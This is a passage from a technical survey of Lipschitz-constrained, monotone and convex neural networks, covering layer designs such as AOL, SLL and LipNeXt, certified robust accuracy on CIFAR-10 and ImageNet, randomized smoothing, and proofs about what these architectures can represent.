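where V has c rows and r columns, with r no larger than c. It reverses the part of the input that is a combination of V's columns and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so it preserves length. If V is the single column (1, −1), for example, the reflector swaps the two inputs. The formula is exact, and the matrix to invert is only r × r. A single reflector can't represent most rotations, but two in a row can produce a rotation. BRONet, an image classifier from 2025, uses block reflectors with Fourier transforms. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, point out that this requires complex numbers, which increase its memory use and computation.

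### Rescaling instead of orthogonality

Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers, which Prach developed with Christoph Lampert, guarantee a norm of at most 1 without an inverse or a series. The layer uses the matrix W = PD, where P is unrestricted and D is a diagonal matrix that rescales each column of P:

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The proof uses the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b². For any vector v, let w = Dv. The squared length of PDv is the sum of (PᵀP)ᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ over all i and j, and each of these terms is at most |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ(wᵢ² + wⱼ²)/2. Since PᵀP is symmetric, the bounds add up to Σᵢ wᵢ²·Σⱼ|PᵀP|ᵢⱼ. By the definition of D, this sum is at most the squared length of v.

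For the matrix P with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), PᵀP has rows (5, 5) and (5, 10), which sum to 10 and 15. AOL therefore divides the first column of P by √10 and the second by √15. The resulting matrix has norm 1 and shrinks vectors in one direction to 0.41 of their length. If the columns of P are perpendicular, AOL only scales them to length 1, which produces an orthogonal matrix. Prach found that a trained AOL layer was very close to orthogonal, although the formula doesn't require it.

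In a convolutional layer, the program computes the scaling factors by convolving the kernel with itself, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the image's size. After training, it can multiply the factors into the weights, and predictions then take the same amount of computation as with an ordinary convolution.

### Residual layers

Many modern networks use residual layers, which add a correction to their input, as in x + f(x). If f has Lipschitz constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, for example when f(x) = x. A convex potential layer (CPL) avoids this by subtracting a correction with a particular form:

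x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W and σ is ReLU or another activation with slopes between 0 and 1. The matrix of slopes of this layer is I − 2M, where M is symmetric and multiplies vectors along its main directions by factors between 0 and 1. The layer's own factors are therefore between −1 and 1, so it can't increase distances.

CPL can represent |x| with a single ReLU. With W = −1 and b = 0, the formula becomes

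x + 2·ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The limit that Anil and colleagues proved for ReLU networks therefore doesn't apply to residual layers. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that a class of 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

CPL estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration. If the estimate is too low, the correction is too large and the layer's Lipschitz constant can exceed 1. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) replace the estimate with AOL's explicit rescaling:

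x − 2WᵀQ⁻²D²σ(Wx + b).

Here Q is a diagonal matrix of learned positive numbers, and D comes from the AOL formula with P = WᵀQ⁻¹. Both kinds of layer are already nonlinear, but Prach and colleagues got better results when they put MaxMin activations between layers.

The table compares the costs of these methods for convolutional layers on images of n × n pixels with c channels.

| Layer | Formula | Work in training | Work per prediction |
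|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | n² inverses of c × c matrices | One convolution, by Fourier transform |
| Exponential (SOC) | I + A + A²/2! + … | About 5 convolutions | About 12 convolutions |
| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | n² inverses of r × r matrices | One convolution, by Fourier transform |
| AOL | PD | One convolution, and the kernel with itself | One convolution |
| CPL | x − (2/‖W‖²)Wᵀσ(Wx + b) | Two convolutions and power iteration | Two convolutions |
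| SLL | x − 2WᵀQ⁻²D²σ(Wx + b) | Two convolutions and AOL's rescaling | Two convolutions |

Doubling the number of channels quadruples the computation in an ordinary convolution, but it multiplies the computation for the Cayley inverses and AOL's rescaling by eight. These extra steps therefore take up a larger share of the total computation in wide networks. For Cayley layers, the extra computation also grows with the area of the image.

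### LipNeXt

LipNeXt is an image classifier that Hu and colleagues presented in January 2026. It uses orthogonal matrices but avoids the cost of reparameterization by storing them directly and updating them in a way that keeps them orthogonal. At each step, the training program computes a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ from the gradient and replaces the stored matrix X with

X · exp(Δ).

The exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. The network can use X without first computing it from other parameters.

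Computing the exponential exactly would be slow, but Δ is small because large networks train with small steps. LipNeXt therefore uses only the first few terms of the exponential's power series. If the square root of the sum of Δ's squared entries is below 0.05, it uses I + Δ + Δ²/2. It adds a cubic term for values up to 0.25 and a fourth-power term for values up to 1, and computes the full exponential only above that. In total, an update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

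In exact arithmetic, the shortest version stretches vectors by at most 0.2 millionths per step, but over 10,000 steps these errors could add up to 0.2% in a single matrix. The program therefore replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each pass through the training data. To find that matrix, it factors X into two orthogonal matrices and a diagonal matrix of stretch factors, then sets the stretch factors to 1. This takes a lot of computation but is done rarely. Between corrections the matrices are only approximately orthogonal, so the guarantee depends on the final correction, much as it depends on the final projection in TensorFlow Lattice.

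To make training more stable, LipNeXt also regularly moves each matrix halfway back towards an earlier version. It does this by applying half of the accumulated updates to the earlier matrix, because averaging the two matrices could destroy orthogonality (the average of I and −I is zero, for example).

LipNeXt has no convolutions. It combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one pixel left, right, up or down and leaving the others in place. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel and wrap around the edges. When the kernel is small compared with the image, such a convolution preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which means it only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign.

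The reason is easiest to see for a single row of pixels. A linear map that preserves lengths also keeps perpendicular inputs perpendicular, but a convolution whose kernel has at least two non-zero weights doesn't always do so. Two inputs are perpendicular if each has a single pixel set to 1, in different positions, and the rest set to 0. Those pixels can be spaced so that the outputs overlap at only one position, where the first non-zero weight of one meets the last non-zero weight of the other. The dot product of the outputs is then the product of those two weights, which isn't zero, so the outputs aren't perpendicular.

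Each LipNeXt block computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b),

where M and R are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, S is the shift, and p is a learned number for each position. Without R, the shift would always move the same channels. In the default setting, it moves a quarter of them. The numbers in p tell the network where each pixel is, which helps because the shift moves pixels at one edge to the opposite edge.

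The activation σ takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels, 75% by default, and leaves the rest unchanged. With a share of 50%, it can represent MaxMin if orthogonal matrices come before and after it, because the larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ is (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2 and the smaller is (x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|)/2.

### Why LipNeXt could grow

Almost all of LipNeXt's parameters are in M and R. With 4,096 channels, each matrix has 16.8 million entries, so the two in each of 32 blocks have about 1.07 billion in total. The table gives training times on ImageNet, adjusted to one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. LiResNet, an earlier network, estimates the norms of its layers by power iteration and penalises large ones.

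| Network | Parameters | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

The smaller LipNeXt has about 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but took less time per pass, partly because its updates require less computation. It also consists mainly of ordinary matrix multiplications and shifts, so Hu and colleagues could train it in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is fast on modern processors but has larger rounding errors. They trained LiResNet with 32-bit numbers because it occasionally produced numbers too large for stable training in bfloat16. BRONet uses complex numbers, so it could not take full advantage of low-precision hardware.

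Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, including an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters that was trained on a smaller set of images. They report that the earlier designs soon stopped benefiting from more parameters, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet was still rising at two billion.

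## How much robustness do Lipschitz networks certify, and at what cost in accuracy?

Researchers compare certified classifiers by their certified robust accuracy (CRA), the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. The certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest image that the network classifies differently, so CRA is a lower bound on the share of test images that the network would classify correctly under every perturbation of that size. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

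The usual radius is 36/255, or 0.141, for colour values from 0 to 1. To certify this radius in a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the correct class's score must exceed every other score by at least 0.2. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, changes each value by about 0.65 of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. Image files store whole levels, so an attacker could change up to 1,296 values by one level each, or a single value by 36 levels, and hardly anyone would notice either change.

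### Progress on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The table shows some of the results that Hu and colleagues collected to compare with LipNeXt, including CRA at two and three times the usual radius. For the last two rows, the training set also included images from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 72/255 | CRA, 108/255 |
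|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

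Most of the improvement since 2021 seems to come from the rest of the network, the loss and the data, rather than from better Lipschitz layers. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BRONet, compared seven kinds of Lipschitz layers in nearly the same network, with the same loss and generated images. CRA at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, and the Cayley layers from 2021 reached 77.7%.

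LipNeXt fits this pattern. A version with 64 million parameters, slightly smaller than BRONet, had a CRA of 71.2%, only 0.6 points higher than BRONet's. The version with 256 million parameters gained another 2 points at 36/255 but lost 2.6 points at 108/255. Without generated images, the AOL network still has the highest CRA in the table at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower than the larger LipNeXt's.

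In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained a small ordinary network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt comes close, with 92.7% clean accuracy, but it needed generated images and far more parameters. About one in eight of LipNeXt's correct answers has a certified radius below 36/255.

### ImageNet

Lipschitz networks trail ordinary classifiers in clean accuracy by much more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The best ordinary classifiers get about 90% of its test images right. LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 41.2% at a perturbation radius of 36/255. BRONet reached 49.3% clean accuracy and 37.6% CRA, or 52.3% and 40.7% after training with two million generated images.

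A radius of 36/255 is also less demanding for larger images. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each value by 0.09 of a grey level. A radius of 1 allows 0.66 of a level per value, about the same as 36/255 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for a radius of 1, which reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% CRA, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. Training for a radius seven times as large thus lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 16 points.

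These results, from January 2026, still seem to be the latest of their kind. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, lists no newer Lipschitz design for classifying images.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, gets its Lipschitz bound from noise instead of from restrictions on the weights. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every value in the image. If the network predicts the winning class with probability p, and p is above 0.5, the certified radius is

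σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.32.

The formula works for any classifier because, as Brau and colleagues explain, averaging over the noise makes Φ⁻¹(p) a Lipschitz function of the image, with constant 1/σ. The class keeps its majority until p falls to 0.5, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. A perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) cannot lower p that far.

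Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it from a sample. It might classify 10,000 noisy copies of the image and compute a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, this limit is 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ. With 100 copies, the maximum is 1.5σ.

Up to one certificate in a thousand may therefore be wrong, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable for security-critical uses. Reducing the error rate requires more noisy copies of each image, and smoothing already runs the network so many times per image that most studies test no more than 1,000 images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network.

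Smoothing also has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A large σ allows large certified radii but hides details the network needs to recognise the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The certificate remains valid if this choice stays the same throughout the certified region, so the second network needs a certificate too. The method takes about 60% more computation per prediction. On CIFAR-10, it certified 15.6% more images at radius 0.5 than earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image, and 15.7% more at radius 1.

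Another remedy is to remove the noise before classification, usually with a diffusion model. This lets engineers use a classifier that wasn't trained on noisy images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise and produces images unlike those in the classifier's training data. They improved certified accuracy by training the classifier on especially harmful examples of these errors.

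Researchers usually test Lipschitz networks at radius 36/255 and smoothed classifiers on ImageNet at larger radii, so few published results are directly comparable. At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies a clearly larger share of images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved the radius formula in 2019, already certified about 37% of the images they tested, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. Lipschitz networks are the better choice when a certificate must hold with certainty or predictions must be fast.

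### A Lipschitz bound alone costs no accuracy

If an ordinary classifier has Lipschitz constant 1,000, dividing all its scores by 1,000 gives a classifier with constant 1 and the same predictions, because the highest score stays the highest. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use this argument against the common belief that Lipschitz networks are inherently less accurate classifiers. The argument doesn't extend to networks that predict a quantity, because dividing their output changes the answer.

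They also prove that a 1-Lipschitz network can separate two classes without error if there is some minimum distance between them. Suppose every possible cat image is at least 2r away from every possible dog image, and let

f(x) = ½ · (distance from x to the nearest dog − distance from x to the nearest cat).

Moving x changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so f is 1-Lipschitz. It is at least r for every cat and at most −r for every dog, so its sign is always right, with a certified radius of at least r. However, a designer would need to know all possible images of cats and dogs to write this function down.

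Training has to find a good approximation from examples, and the loss affects which one it finds. For two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a standard loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))),

where τ is a setting called the temperature, which most software leaves at 1. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives its correct answers a score of 0.2 in the right direction and its mistakes a score of 0.2 in the wrong direction. At τ = 1, the loss has a slope only 1.2 times as steep for a mistake as for a correct answer. A training step then widens margins that are already on the right side almost as strongly as it corrects mistakes. At τ = 50, the slope is about 22,000 times as steep for a mistake, so correct answers have almost no influence.

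Béthune and colleagues show that a very low temperature gives the largest average margin, but on some data sets the network then misclassifies almost half the examples. A very high temperature favours accuracy over margins. With a suitable temperature, their small Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Prach and Lampert confirmed that the loss matters by training one 1-Lipschitz architecture with a loss that has an adjustable setting. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and a CRA of zero, and another gave 76.8% clean accuracy and a CRA of 61.7%. The architecture can therefore do well on either measure, but none of the settings they tried did well on both.

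### Too little capacity or too little data?

Lai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to limited capacity. They prove a limit on how well a network can achieve large margins across its training images, and the limit is tighter for smaller Lipschitz constants. Their loss therefore gives less weight to images that already have large margins. On ImageNet, this change alone raised LiResNet's CRA from 35.3% to 36.6% and its clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8%.

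Larger networks also raise CRA on ImageNet. In a test with 400 of the classes and a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues quadrupled the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt, which raised its CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less. At a fixed width, CRA rose from 26.2% with 32 layers to 26.9% with 64, and did not improve further with 128.

On CIFAR-10, network capacity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to certified robustness. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network that classified almost every training image correctly with a certified radius of 1, seven times the usual radius, but it did much worse on test images. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy.

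An artificial example shows why robust classification can require a lot of data. Suppose each input has 20 coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and the correct class is an arbitrary function of them. The input also has one more coordinate, which is tiny but whose sign always gives the correct class. An ordinary classifier can use this last coordinate alone. A robust classifier cannot rely on it, because a tiny perturbation can erase it. It has to learn the class for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of the other coordinates, and because the function is arbitrary, it cannot infer the class of one combination from examples of others.

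Photographs seem to contain similar faint clues. Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 perpendicular components, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 2,560 components account for 2% of the variation. Using these alone, an ordinary network classified 85% of the test images correctly, while a Lipschitz network had a CRA of 9%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Much of the missing accuracy therefore seems to depend on patterns so faint that a small perturbation can remove or reverse them.

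Generated images supply some of the missing data. When Hu and colleagues trained still larger versions of LipNeXt on the original CIFAR images, clean accuracy rose but CRA fell. With generated images, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised CRA from 79.2% to 81.7%. This fits Prach and Lampert's expectation that larger networks will help once there is more data. But the generated images also bring in information from outside CIFAR, because the earlier project they come from filtered them, according to Prach and Lampert, with a model trained on 940 million images.

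Closing the gap with more data may take an impractical amount of computation. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate for adversarial training, which trains networks on deliberately perturbed images but doesn't guarantee robustness. Training one such network to 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Approaching the estimated ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations. The estimate concerns a different kind of perturbation, so it is only a rough guide to what Lipschitz networks would need.

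### Is a small Euclidean ball the right threat?

Few users of an image classifier face an attacker who can move an image only a tiny Euclidean distance. Someone who can edit the file can usually change it much more, and so can ordinary accidents. Brightening every value of a CIFAR image by 5 grey levels moves it almost eight times as far as the usual certified radius of 36/255. A sticker that covers 5 × 5 pixels and changes each value there by half the full range moves it about 31 times as far. A certificate at the usual radius covers neither change. Random noise is also a weak reason to want a certificate, because small random disturbances are rarely harmful, as Brau and colleagues note.

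One reply is that a classifier should at least withstand invisible changes. Brau and colleagues point out that many defences without guarantees worked against known attacks but later failed against better ones. A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including untried ones.

The same reasoning also gives certificates for other norms, and for text, where the radius is the number of edits. Converting a Euclidean certificate to another norm is less useful. For example, a common test allows an attacker to change every value by up to 8 grey levels, which on CIFAR-10 can move an image 12 times as far in Euclidean distance as the usual certified radius.

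The case for a Lipschitz bound is strongest when designers can match the bound to known measurement errors, as in LHCb's trigger. The radius of 36/255 used for photographs does not correspond to a real disturbance in this way, so it is useful mainly for comparing methods.

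## Which functions can each kind of network represent, and how large must it be?

People who call constrained networks "less expressive" may mean any of three problems. The true function may lack the guaranteed property, so that no network with that property can fit it well. The function may have the property, but the architecture may need an enormous number of units to approximate it. Or a small, accurate network may exist, but training doesn't find it. The remedy is to drop the constraint in the first case, change the architecture in the second, and change the starting weights and the training method in the third.

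A designer can estimate the cost of a missing property from a few values of the true function f. In each of these cases, every function with the property is wrong by at least s/2 at one of the points:

- f falls by s when a monotone input rises.
- The value of f halfway between two points is s above the average of its values at those points, but the network must be convex.
- f changes by s more than L times the distance between two points, but the network's Lipschitz constant can't exceed L.

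For example, x² rises by 0.75 between x = 0.5 and x = 1, but the output of a network with Lipschitz constant 1 can rise by at most 0.5 there. The network's error must therefore be at least 0.125 somewhere in that interval, however many units it has.

An architecture may also be unable to approximate some functions in the class it was designed for. For instance, ReLU networks with non-negative weights are always convex, so they can't approximate most monotone functions. A universal approximation theorem for a class shows that the architecture can come arbitrarily close to every function in the class on a bounded region. It doesn't guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it.

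### Monotone functions from steps on a grid

Suppose f is continuous and never falls in any of its d inputs, which range from 0 to 1. Lay a grid over the inputs, and for each grid point p let

hₚ(x) = f(p) + K · min(0, x₁ − p₁, …, x_d − p_d).

The function hₚ(x) equals f(p) wherever x is at least as large as p in every coordinate. Elsewhere it is lower, and a large K makes it drop steeply. Let F(x) be the largest hₚ(x) over all grid points p.

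At a grid point q, F equals f. The term for p = q is f(q). If p is at most q in every input, its term is f(p), which is at most f(q). Any other p exceeds q by at least one grid step in some input, and a large enough K makes its term less than f(q).

A point x between grid points lies in a cell with lowest corner a and highest corner b. Since f and F are monotone and agree at the corners, f(x) and F(x) both lie between f(a) and f(b). The error is at most f(b) − f(a), which shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer.

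F is a maximum of minima of non-decreasing linear functions. Applying the construction to −f(1 − x) and then reversing the transformation gives a minimum of maxima, which is Sill's min-max network. The proof uses one term per grid point, so a grid spacing of 0.1 gives 121 terms for two inputs and about 26 billion for ten.

### How many layers monotone networks need

Networks with non-negative weights and sigmoid units are also universal. Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that d hidden layers are enough for d inputs. Runje and Shankaranarayana use this theorem for their own network. In *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) reduced the number of hidden layers to three for any number of inputs. They use threshold units, which output 1 if their sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

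The monotonic network can exactly reproduce the scores of n past loan applicants if those scores are consistent with monotonicity. The applicants are numbered from the lowest score, y₁, to the highest, yₙ.

1. The first hidden layer compares a new applicant with each past applicant on each input, which takes d·n units.
2. The second has one unit per past applicant, which is active if the new applicant is at least as good on every input.
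3. In the third, unit i is active if the new applicant is at least as good on every input as at least one of the applicants i to n.
4. The output adds yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁ for every active unit i, with y₀ = 0.

For past applicant j, exactly third-layer units 1 to j are active, so the differences add up to yⱼ. To approximate a continuous function, the designer uses its values on a fine grid as the data.

One hidden layer is not enough. In an example adapted from Mikulincer and Reichman, a score that rewards balance is 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 1 at (1, 1). Units that are active at (0, 0) are active at all four points, so they only add a constant. Any other unit that is active at (1, 1) is also active at (2, 0) if its first weight is the larger one, and at (0, 2) otherwise. The network's output must therefore rise at least as much from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 2), added together,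 as it does from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score doesn't rise at all to the first two points, but it rises by 1 to the third, so the network can't represent it. Whether two hidden layers are enough is an open question.

Sartor and colleagues extended the three-layer result to activations that level off on only one side. With non-negative weights, three hidden layers are enough if the activations level off on alternating sides. With non-positive weights, four layers are enough, even if every unit uses the same activation, such as ReLU. In the proof, they scale up the weights until each unit is almost a step function, then combine the steps much as the threshold network does. The result helps explain why Runje and Shankaranarayana got good results with only a few layers, although the older theorem required more layers as the number of inputs grew.

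### Monotone functions that need huge monotone networks

As the inputs to a threshold network with non-negative weights rise, units can switch on but never off. Suppose such a network gives different scores to n applicants, each at least as good as the previous one on every input. Each new score requires at least one more active unit in the first layer, so that layer needs at least n − 1 units. Ordinary threshold networks can fit n well-separated points with only on the order of √n units.

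For a function with Lipschitz constant L, Mikulincer and Reichman's construction reaches error ε with

(d + 2) · (L√d/ε)^d

units. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 units for two inputs and 1.2 × 10¹⁶ for ten. A cleverer construction might need far fewer for a particular function.

Some monotone functions, however, require large networks if the weights must be non-negative. Mikulincer and Reichman describe one that ordinary threshold networks can approximate to any fixed accuracy with a number of units polynomial in d. A threshold network with non-negative weights needs at least exp(d^α) units, for some fixed α > 0, to approximate the same function with error below 1/2.

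The function comes from the theory of logic circuits. Its inputs record which edges of a graph are present, and its value never falls when an edge is added. Éva Tardos showed that small circuits can compute it, but that circuits made only of AND and OR gates must be exponentially large. To allow inputs between 0 and 1, Mikulincer and Reichman treat each input as the probability that an edge is present and take the function's expected value. A small circuit of AND and OR gates can replace any threshold unit with non-negative weights, so a small monotone network for this function would yield a small AND/OR circuit for it, contradicting Tardos's result.

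This lower bound applies only to threshold networks with non-negative weights. Networks that integrate a positive slope or add a steep line to a Lipschitz-bounded network use weights of both signs, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### Convex functions from tangent planes

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. The maximum of several tangents is therefore a convex function that never exceeds the original and equals it at the points of tangency. For x², the tangent at p is 2px − p², which is (x − p)² below the curve. If k tangents touch the curve at the centres of k equal parts of the interval from 0 to 1, every x in the interval is within 1/(2k) of one of those centres, so the error is at most 1/(4k²). The error is at most 0.01 with five tangents and 0.0025 with ten.

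An ICNN can compute the maximum of the five tangents with four hidden units:

0.2x − 0.01 + 0.4 · [ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.8)].

With more inputs, the number of tangent planes can become enormous while the network stays small. Take the sum of ten squares, x₁² + … + x₁₀², and a permitted error of 0.01. A grid of tangent points needs 16 positions per input, which makes 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, planes. An ICNN can instead approximate each square with 16 tangents, using 15 hidden units per square, and add the results, which takes 150 units in total. Both methods produce the same function, because the sum of the highest tangents for each input is the highest of all the possible sums.

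Tangents require the slopes of the true function, which a designer often doesn't know. *Structure-Preserving Reconstruction of Convex Lipschitz Functionals on Hilbert Spaces from Finite Samples* needs only its values at sample points ξₙ. The method tries many slope vectors p of length at most L. For each one, it raises or lowers a plane with that slope until the plane touches the data from below:

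p · x + minₙ (f(ξₙ) − p · ξₙ).

The maximum of these planes is convex, and its Lipschitz constant is at most L because no plane is steeper than L. With enough samples and slopes, it can approximate any function that is both convex and L-Lipschitz. The bound on the number of slopes grows like ε^(−d), where d is the number of dimensions the slopes span.

### Why input-convex networks can need many layers

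An ICNN can represent the maximum of any finite list of linear functions t₁, t₂, …, tₖ by adding them one at a time. If m is the maximum so far, the next step is

max(m, t) = t + ReLU(m − t).

The weight on the hidden result m is 1, which satisfies the sign rule, and t comes directly from the input. This takes k − 1 hidden layers with one unit each.

*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* proves that an ICNN needs at least n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n inputs exactly. The proof represents a maximum of linear functions as the smallest convex shape that contains their slope vectors, so max(x₁, x₂, x₃) becomes a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Adding two functions adds every point of one shape to every point of the other, and applying ReLU extends a shape to the smallest convex shape that also contains the origin. A sum is a triangle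 only if at least one of the shapes in it is already a triangle with the same proportions, so adding line segments, for example, never gives a triangle. The same is true of the n-cornered shape for n inputs, so the network can't create that shape by addition alone. It starts from a single point and each ReLU layer adds at most one corner, so it needs at least n − 1 of these layers to reach n corners.

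An ordinary network can instead find the maximum of n inputs by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the winners in pairs, and so on, which takes four rounds for sixteen inputs. An ICNN with ReLU can't do this, because max(u, v) = u + ReLU(v − u) puts a weight of −1 on the hidden result u. This limitation comes from ReLU, not convexity. If each unit computes the maximum of two numbers directly, the rounds need no negative weights, and the number of layers grows only like log n.

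Ordinary networks need even fewer layers in principle. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that a network with two hidden layers can reproduce any ReLU network exactly. Earlier researchers had conjectured that computing the maximum of n inputs takes about log₂ n hidden layers. For the maximum of 16 inputs, an ordinary network therefore needs 2 hidden layers, compared with 15 for an ICNN.

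With the known constructions, the ICNN is much the smaller of the two networks. It has 15 layers of one unit each, whereas one of the two proofs by Brunck and colleagues adds and subtracts n!·2^(n−2) pieces, which is more than 10¹⁷ for 16 inputs. That proof also divides by n!. With whole-number weights, computing the maximum exactly still takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* cites an ordinary network that approximates the maximum with two hidden layers and on the order of n² units.

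The same paper shows that even convex functions of three inputs can require deep ICNNs. For any number k, there is one that no ICNN with k hidden layers can represent exactly. An ICNN with on the order of k² layers can represent it, and so can an ordinary network with two. These lower bounds apply only to exact representation, so a shallower ICNN might still approximate such functions closely enough for practical use.

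ReLU networks with only non-negative weights are monotone and convex, and their slopes never fall when an input rises. For piecewise-linear functions of two inputs without constant terms, these three conditions are also sufficient. With three inputs, they are not. The function

max(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y), x + y + z)

meets all three, but no non-negative ReLU network can represent it. No one has yet found a complete description of the functions that can be represented.

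### Lipschitz functions from cones

A similar construction works for a function f with Lipschitz constant 1. Choose sample points p and let

F(x) = maxₚ (f(p) − ‖x − p‖).

Each term is a cone that falls away from its sample point with slope 1. F has Lipschitz constant at most 1, equals f at the sample points and never exceeds f. If the nearest sample is at distance r from x, the error is at most 2r.

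A minimum of linear functions with slope 1 can approximate each cone, so a maximum of such minima can approximate F. An architecture is therefore universal if it can build maxima and minima of these linear functions without exceeding its Lipschitz bound. Ordinary ReLU networks with norm-limited layers can't do this even for max(x, −x) = |x|, because they lose part of the slope.

Anil and colleagues proved that networks that sort pairs of units can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, for any of the usual p-norms on the input, including Euclidean distance. Their proof constructs the maximum of two networks by running them side by side, sorting the two outputs and keeping the larger. For Euclidean distance, each row of the first weight matrix has length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix add up to at most 1.

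Certified image classifiers usually limit the spectral norm of every layer instead, and the proof doesn't apply to them. Even copying an input, from x to (x, x), has spectral norm √2, so running two networks side by side can exceed the limit. Anil and colleagues left open whether such networks are universal, although in experiments they found no function that the networks failed to approximate.

Prach later proved that the common activation MaxMin, which sorts pairs, does restrict these networks. They can't represent a function shaped like the letter N, such as

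max(min(x, −x), x − 2),

which has slope 1 up to x = 0, slope −1 up to x = 1 and slope 1 after that. To see why, take two inputs very far apart on either side of the bends. Their outputs are almost as far apart as the inputs, so no layer may shorten long distances by a fixed fraction. But if a pair of units changes order somewhere along the line, sorting it does exactly that. The pairs can therefore never change order, and without such a change the function can't bend.

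Prach and Lampert's N-activation applies an N-shaped function to each unit. This removes the restriction in theory, but it hardly improved trained classifiers, which suggests something else was limiting them.

Residual networks can sort pairs with ReLU. If W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer

x − 2Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx)

turns (x₁, x₂) into (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)). *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* builds two universality theorems on this. One allows any width and depth but puts no separate limit on the first linear map, requiring only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz. That is hard to enforce during training, and the theorem doesn't cover published networks that limit the first map to norm 1.

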